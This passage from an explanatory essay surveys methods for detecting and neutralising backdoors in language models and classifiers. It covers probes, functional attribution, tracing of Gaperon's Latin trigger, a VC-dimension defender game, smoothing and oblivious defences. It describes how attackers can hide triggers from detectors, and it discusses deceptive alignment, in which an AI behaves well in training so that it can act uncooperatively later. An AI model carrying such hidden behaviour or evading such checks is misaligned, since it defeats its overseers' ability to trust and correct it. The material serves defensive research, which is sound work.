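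More simply, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three triggered inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four ordinary inputs score 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are 12 ways to pair a triggered input with an ordinary one, and the triggered input scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

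Some detectors are linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger. According to the same paper, the pattern might not hold for a different family of models or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

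Keenan and colleagues test whether examples of trusted behaviour can account for an output, without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on that output and on a small set of trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same internal processes, their losses should rise and fall together. A weak correlation with the trusted examples suggests that something unusual produced the output.

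The method, called functional attribution, needs no clean model and no training data. Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor in language models, including in models whose activations had been disguised. On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a combined measure of a defence's effectiveness, against 0.83 for the next best.

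They attribute its success to the backdoor's stealth. A backdoor that leaves ordinary replies unchanged must depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect those replies. Changing the weights along these combinations disrupts the payload but hardly changes the model's replies to the trusted examples, which produces the weak correlation.

An AUROC of 0.98 is still far too low to find a very rare trigger in a record of past conversations. On average, 2% of ordinary inputs score higher than a triggered one, which is 20 million in a billion. The detector is more useful when a false alarm does little harm, such as when it only leads to a second check before the model sends money or deletes files. Keenan and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the detector flags adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

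### Inside the Gaperon models

Researchers have traced a backdoor from trigger to payload in the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after three Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one component's activation with its average value after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry information about the trigger.

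The models detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The researchers listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text already in French or German. In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, when chance would rarely produce even one. In all three model sizes, the lists shared at least three heads.

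This overlap is a problem for detectors that search for strange internal activity, because much of the activity after the trigger also occurs when the model writes French normally. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the components responsible for a known behaviour instead. To detect a harmful payload this way, a defender needs some idea of what behaviour to look for.

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays there through the middle layers. In the final layer, a component that processes each position separately turns the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

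At many of those layers, a probe trained to tell French from English classifies the activations as English. An auditor who used such a probe on layers 17 to 26 would see no sign of the coming switch. But disrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch completely, which means the signal must be there. This disruption also damages the model's ordinary abilities, so it is a poor way to remove the backdoor.

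In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for something more precise to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and searched for features that were active after the trigger but not during ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature by F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most triggered prompts and few others. To test whether the feature controlled the behaviour, they switched the feature off after the trigger and on in prompts without the trigger.

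Many features that detected the trigger almost perfectly had little effect on what the model wrote. The researchers' default type of autoencoder, trained on Gaperon's normal mixture of text, gave a best F1 of 0.946 for each language at layer 15 of the 8B model. With these autoencoders, switching on features for the French trigger caused the model to continue up to 95% of ordinary prompts in French. The highest figure for German was 7%. Switching off the candidate features reduced the rate of triggered language switching by up to 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German.

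The best detector and the best control did not always come from the same autoencoder, so these figures don't describe a single feature. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, which may explain why it was so hard to induce. But Antoun and colleagues found the same gap between detection and control when they compared parts of the network. Features in the attention and feed-forward components were often good detectors but poor controls, while some features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, could stop or start the switch.

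An auditor with a good detector could therefore block triggered prompts without being able to repair the model. All three studies also began with a known trigger. They explain how the Gaperon backdoors work, but the researchers could not have run the same comparisons without knowing the trigger.

### How much this weakens the argument

Most of these methods succeed without measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs, which supports the claim that such accuracy can't reveal a backdoor. Khilar reads weights, Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, and Keenan and colleagues disturb the weights and watch the effects. Activation matching starts by building an excellent predictor of the suspect model's activations on ordinary conversations. The useful information comes from the individual prompts on which that predictor later fails, and averaging across prompts would hide those failures.

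Free samples are a bigger problem for the argument because they are outputs that a tester can obtain without knowing the trigger. Srivastava's proof that testers can't search efficiently assumes that replies to untriggered inputs contain no trace of the backdoor. This assumption is false for a model that outputs poisoned examples from its training data.

The effect on a predictor's score could be large if testers included free samples. Suppose the backdoored model writes a particular ten-token trigger in 1% of free samples, while a clean model would do so with probability 10^-47. The KL divergence from the backdoored model to the clean one is then at least

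$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-47}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 1.03 \text{ nats per sample.}$$

That is about ten million times the 10^-7 nats that a rare trigger added to the average loss on ordinary prompts. The two models can still agree closely when a user supplies the question, which is how people normally test and use a chatbot. A worse score on free samples would show only that the models differ, which could also result from harmless fine-tuning. Microsoft's scanner reveals more because it searches the samples for recurring strings and then tests what those strings do.

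Searching for leaks can also give a buyer much better evidence than ordinary testing. In the earlier example, a model had a 1% chance of having a backdoor, and a million uneventful prompts lowered that chance only to 0.999%. If the scanner catches 36 in 41 such backdoors and never flags a clean model, a scan that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.12%. This holds only if the suspected backdoor resembles those the scanner was tested on. For something like the Voldemort backdoor or the secret loyalty, the improvement could be close to zero.

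The studies probably make detection look easier than it would be against a determined attacker, since most of the backdoors came from researchers who weren't trying to defeat the detection method being tested. Khilar's attacker did try, and succeeded without any tradeoff. Still, there may be a limit to how well training can hide a trigger. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that training on poisoned examples can install only triggers that the training process can learn, and that an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger. If Kaneko is right, an attacker who can only plant documents on the web can't create anything like the signature backdoor, though an attacker who delivers the finished model can still build one by hand.

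## When agreement on ordinary inputs is enough

Suppose a bank's loan classifier looks only at income and must approve every income between two limits and refuse the rest. The clean version approves incomes from 20,000 to 80,000, and applicants' incomes are spread widely over that range. To refuse everyone who earns exactly 50,000, a dishonest firm would have to move one of the limits past 50,000, and the classifier would then refuse a large share of ordinary applicants too. With a model this simple, a close match on ordinary applications rules out an exception in the middle of the range.

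A language model can make far more exceptions. Christiano and colleagues worked out, up to a constant factor, how the protection depends on the number of exceptions a type of model can make.

### A game about a single input

The result concerns a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and come from an agreed class, such as all rules with two income limits. The attacker knows the defender's method.

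1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f* and the trigger.
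5. The defender says whether the input is the trigger.

The defender has the function's full description and can run it on as many random inputs as they like. Guessing wins half the time.

Unlike the testers in earlier sections, who had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, this defender has to decide whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano and colleagues chose this question because cryptographic backdoors can make it hopeless to determine whether a model has a backdoor. It is also easier, because the defender sees the trigger. The owner of the geography model would only have to recognise that something was wrong when a question containing "Quartz ledger:" arrived, without having to find the phrase in advance.

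### Why the trigger has to be random

Consider the functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With ten-bit inputs, there are 1,024 such functions, one for each input. Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. They could then choose as f the function that answers 1 at the trigger, and as f* a function that answers 1 at some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of planting one. The two functions differ on only two of the 1,024 inputs. Whether the defender receives f or f*, they see a function that answers 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so they can only guess which function they were given.

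In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. Suppose f returns 1 only at input 37. The referee then draws a trigger, which is almost certainly some other input, such as 600. The attacker must then use the only function in the class that returns 1 at input 600. The defender can therefore win 1,023 times out of 1,024 by calling an input the trigger whenever the function returns 1. But if the attacker could place f's 1 at random and then pick that same input as the trigger, the defender would again have to guess.

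### VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how freely a class of functions can assign answers. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every pattern of 0s and 1s on those inputs, some function in the class produces that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Rules with two income limits have a VC dimension of 2. For incomes of 30,000 and 60,000, one rule approves both, another approves neither, another approves only the lower, and another approves only the higher. If the set also includes 45,000, no rule can approve 30,000 and 60,000 but refuse 45,000. The functions that output 1 on a single input have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

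Let d be the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win against any attacker with a probability of at least

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\right),$$

and that for any defender there is an attacker who keeps this probability down to

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\right).$$

The defender's chance of winning therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1/d.

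### Learning the original from the suspect

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered on the current input. The defender's only evidence is the suspect function's answers on ordinary inputs, but nearly all of these match the original's.

For the income rules with ε = 0.001, the defender draws 200 random incomes, records the suspect's answers, and uses them to predict the answer for the income being checked. A known learning method does this with an error rate of at most d/201, or about 1%. The prediction can also be wrong if the batch contains an income whose answer the attacker changed, which happens in at most 20% of batches. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with a few thousand fresh batches and calls the input the trigger if most predictions disagree with the suspect's actual answer. The defender wins at least 97% of the time.

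Batches must contain many more than d inputs for the predictions to be accurate. But larger batches are more likely to include altered answers, so they can't contain many more than 1/ε inputs. A batch can meet both conditions only if 1/ε is much larger than d.

An attacker wins when the class is flexible enough that its functions' answers need not follow any pattern. The attacker picks d inputs that the class shatters, makes d − 1 of them equally common, and sets f's answers on those by coin toss. After the referee draws one of the d − 1 inputs as the trigger, the attacker reverses only the answer there. The new answers still look like coin tosses, and the answers on the other inputs give no clue to the original one. If ε is at least 1/(d − 1), the defender can only guess.

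### Two limits and a billion weights

For the income rules, the defender is guaranteed to win 99% of the time if the attacker changes the answer on at most one in 3,000 ordinary inputs. A model with a billion weights has a much larger VC dimension than these rules do, though nobody knows the exact figure.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that a network built from units such as ReLUs, with W weights and L layers, has a VC dimension between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, where c and C are constants. As an illustration, if both constants were 1, a network with a billion weights and 30 layers would have a VC dimension of roughly 5 or 6 × 10^11. The true constants could change this figure considerably, and transformers are not networks of this kind.

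Counting functions is a simpler way to get a firm upper limit on the VC dimension, and it works for any type of network. A class needs at least 2^d functions to shatter d inputs. A billion 16-bit weights take up 16 billion bits, so they can describe at most 2^(16 billion) functions, and the VC dimension can't exceed 16 billion. The formula allows a higher VC dimension because it assumes weights of unlimited precision. At the 16 billion limit, the defender would be sure of winning 99% of the time only if the attacker changed no more than one answer in 24 trillion. Each batch would then contain about five trillion inputs.

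If one answer in a billion is altered, as in the earlier examples, the theorem does not guarantee that the defender can do better than chance. This guarantee is for the worst case over every distribution and every function the weights could describe. Ordinary training probably produces only a small and fairly regular subset of those functions, and a defender who could describe that subset might do much better.

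The theorem also covers only functions with two possible answers. The owner of a language model could meet this condition by asking a yes-or-no question about each reply, such as whether it agrees with the user's guess.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do efficiently. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, to any desired accuracy, the defender can use it in the same voting procedure. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

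The class of all circuits of reasonable size is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose 0-or-1 outputs look random to anyone without its key, and obfuscates it. After the referee draws the trigger, the attacker alters the key so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger. The attacker then hard-codes the opposite output for the trigger and obfuscates the result.

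The two functions differ on one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would win easily, because the VC dimension of such circuits is tiny compared with 2^n. But a defender with limited time can't tell whether anyone has altered the key or whether the answer on the trigger is correct.

A large transformer can carry out many computations of this sort, so no fast defence is likely to work for every computation its weights could describe. A particular trained model may still be defensible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although it could produce a model that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

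### Decision trees

Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^-k of them reach any given leaf that comes after tests of k different bits. The defender runs the suspect tree once, on the input in hand, and calls the input the trigger if it reaches a leaf that is too deep.

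Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than one answer in 100 million. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf receiving at most one input in 10,000, which is a leaf at depth 14 or more. A clean tree has at most 100 such leaves, so false alarms occur on at most 1% of inputs.

The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. The share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, so this product must be below 10^-8. Since the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree receives more than one input in 10,000 at least 99% of the time. In those cases, its leaf in the backdoored tree must receive less than one in 10,000, so the defender rejects the trigger.

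The defence takes no longer than using the tree normally, whereas known ways of learning such trees need many examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the model computed its answer. They hope similar defences exist for other models, but a simple version fails for logical formulas.

In an example Thomas Read found, the original formula answers 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The backdoored formula also answers 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which changes the answer on exactly one input. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that is almost never active, and a defender could watch for that part to activate. Read then rewrote the formula, without changing its answers, so that on random inputs every step receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A defender might have to simplify the rewritten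 formula before looking for rarely active parts.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

An owner may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding the trigger or knowing whether the model has a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method for models whose output is a score between −1 and 1. The owner makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores of two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.8r/σ, whatever backdoor the model contains, so a backdoor that relies on a small change to the input has little effect.

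For an input of n numbers, the averaging raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√n, where L limits how sharply the correct score can change from one input to another. This bound assumes that the correct score is smooth in this sense and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. The owner can measure the accuracy on real cases.

With n = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the average error rises by at most 0.1. But the score is guaranteed to change by no more than 0.25 only between inputs that are at most 0.03 apart. If the input is a string of bits, flipping one bit moves it about 30 times that far. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a choice of σ for which the number of flips the guarantee covers grows in proportion to √n. For a model with an initial error of 0.05, however, n would have to be about nine billion before the guarantee covered one flip. These bounds are worst cases, so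 the method may work much better in practice.

An attacker who knows σ can make larger changes to the input, or adapt the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code so that it tolerates the noise. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on every input near the one they care about. Those inputs can be such a small share of ordinary inputs that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

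The smoothness assumption also fails for text, where changing one word, such as "Peru" to "Chile", can rightly change the whole answer. Random noise doesn't reliably remove a trigger either. If the owner deletes each word with a probability of 10%, both words of "Quartz ledger:" survive in 81% of the copies, and most of the copies still produce the payload.

### Asking different questions

A more promising idea is to avoid running the model on the suspicious input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

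One example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 20 and 30, a user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct answers are 67 and 83. The user then asks the program to add those, which gives 50 modulo 100, and so never asks for 20 + 30 directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating them with other random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right result almost every time.

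The mistakes in this example are scattered at random, but an attacker can choose where to put them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a different construction for models, which works if the correct score is close to a linear function of the input's n numbers and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. To score a suspicious application, the bank draws two random applications that lie on a straight line with it. It runs the model on those two and extends the line through their scores to estimate the suspicious application's score. It repeats this many times and takes the median estimate.

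The bank chooses the pair so that each application by itself is an ordinary random one. To corrupt the result, the firm would have to make the model wrong on a noticeable share of ordinary applications, and the bank would detect this in its accuracy test. So agreement on ordinary inputs is enough here, even though the attacker chose the suspicious application.

The number of times the bank has to run the model doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a new linear model takes a number of examples that grows with n. But extending the line magnifies errors. The basic guarantee requires the model's ordinary scores to be 20n times as accurate as the final score (2,000 times for an input of 100 numbers), and the attacker can still move the final score anywhere within its margin of error. If the noise in the correct scores is harmless and the bank has some correctly scored examples, a refined version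 reduces the magnification from the order of n to the order of n^(9/10) and prevents the attacker from pushing the expected score up or down. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow very quickly with the degree.

Another construction in the same paper produces an entire clean classifier. It assumes that the correct answers are close to a weighted sum of simple patterns in the input's bits, where every pattern has a substantial weight. The bank builds this sum by querying the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimating their weights from fresh, honest data. An attacker who changes few answers can't add or remove a pattern, so the bank gets essentially the same classifier whether or not the model had a backdoor.

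This works only if the suspect model is very accurate. If a decision tree of depth 4 gives the correct answers for 16-bit inputs, the guarantee applies only if the suspect model makes at most one mistake in about 9,000 inputs. For a tree of depth 10 and 1,024-bit inputs, the limit is one mistake in about 38 million.

Some structure of this kind is necessary, because if the answer on one input gives no information about the answer on any other, the bank can't replace a suspicious question with different ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the distribution of inputs, cleaning a model by querying it can't in general take fewer resources than learning a new one from examples.

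Language models don't meet these conditions. Sentences are not evenly spread over a region, and nobody knows how to work out the capital of Peru by combining the answers to random questions. The nearest equivalent is probably to have another model paraphrase each prompt. That might remove a trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:", but it would leave a trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning, such as an obsession with Harry Potter.

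### When the attacker picks the trigger

The two theories restrict the attacker in opposite ways. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution and the original function, but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the suspicious input, but not the correct answers or the distribution. The second setup is closer to the situation of a bank with a dishonest supplier. The people who planted the known backdoors in language models chose their own triggers, mostly phrases that ordinary users would never type.

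The VC theorem doesn't cover a trigger like that, because a random draw from ordinary inputs would never produce it. An owner could still use the defender's method by training a new model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts and comparing the two on each prompt that arrives. The new model would probably not learn the backdoor, so the two would disagree when "Quartz ledger:" appeared. They might also disagree on many harmless but unusual prompts, since training on ordinary prompts does little to determine how the new model answers unusual ones. The theorem doesn't limit how often these false alarms occur.

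Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act uncooperatively later. As the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the strength of that analogy limits what the results can show. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model and its training rather than being drawn at random. Training a second model in a similar way could produce the same deception, and the two models would then agree even on the inputs that trigger it.

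For this reason, Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might find the part of the model that detects whether it is still in training. The developer of such a model can also examine the training process and its data, which the defender in the game cannot. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could compute the right answer and compare it with the circuit's output.
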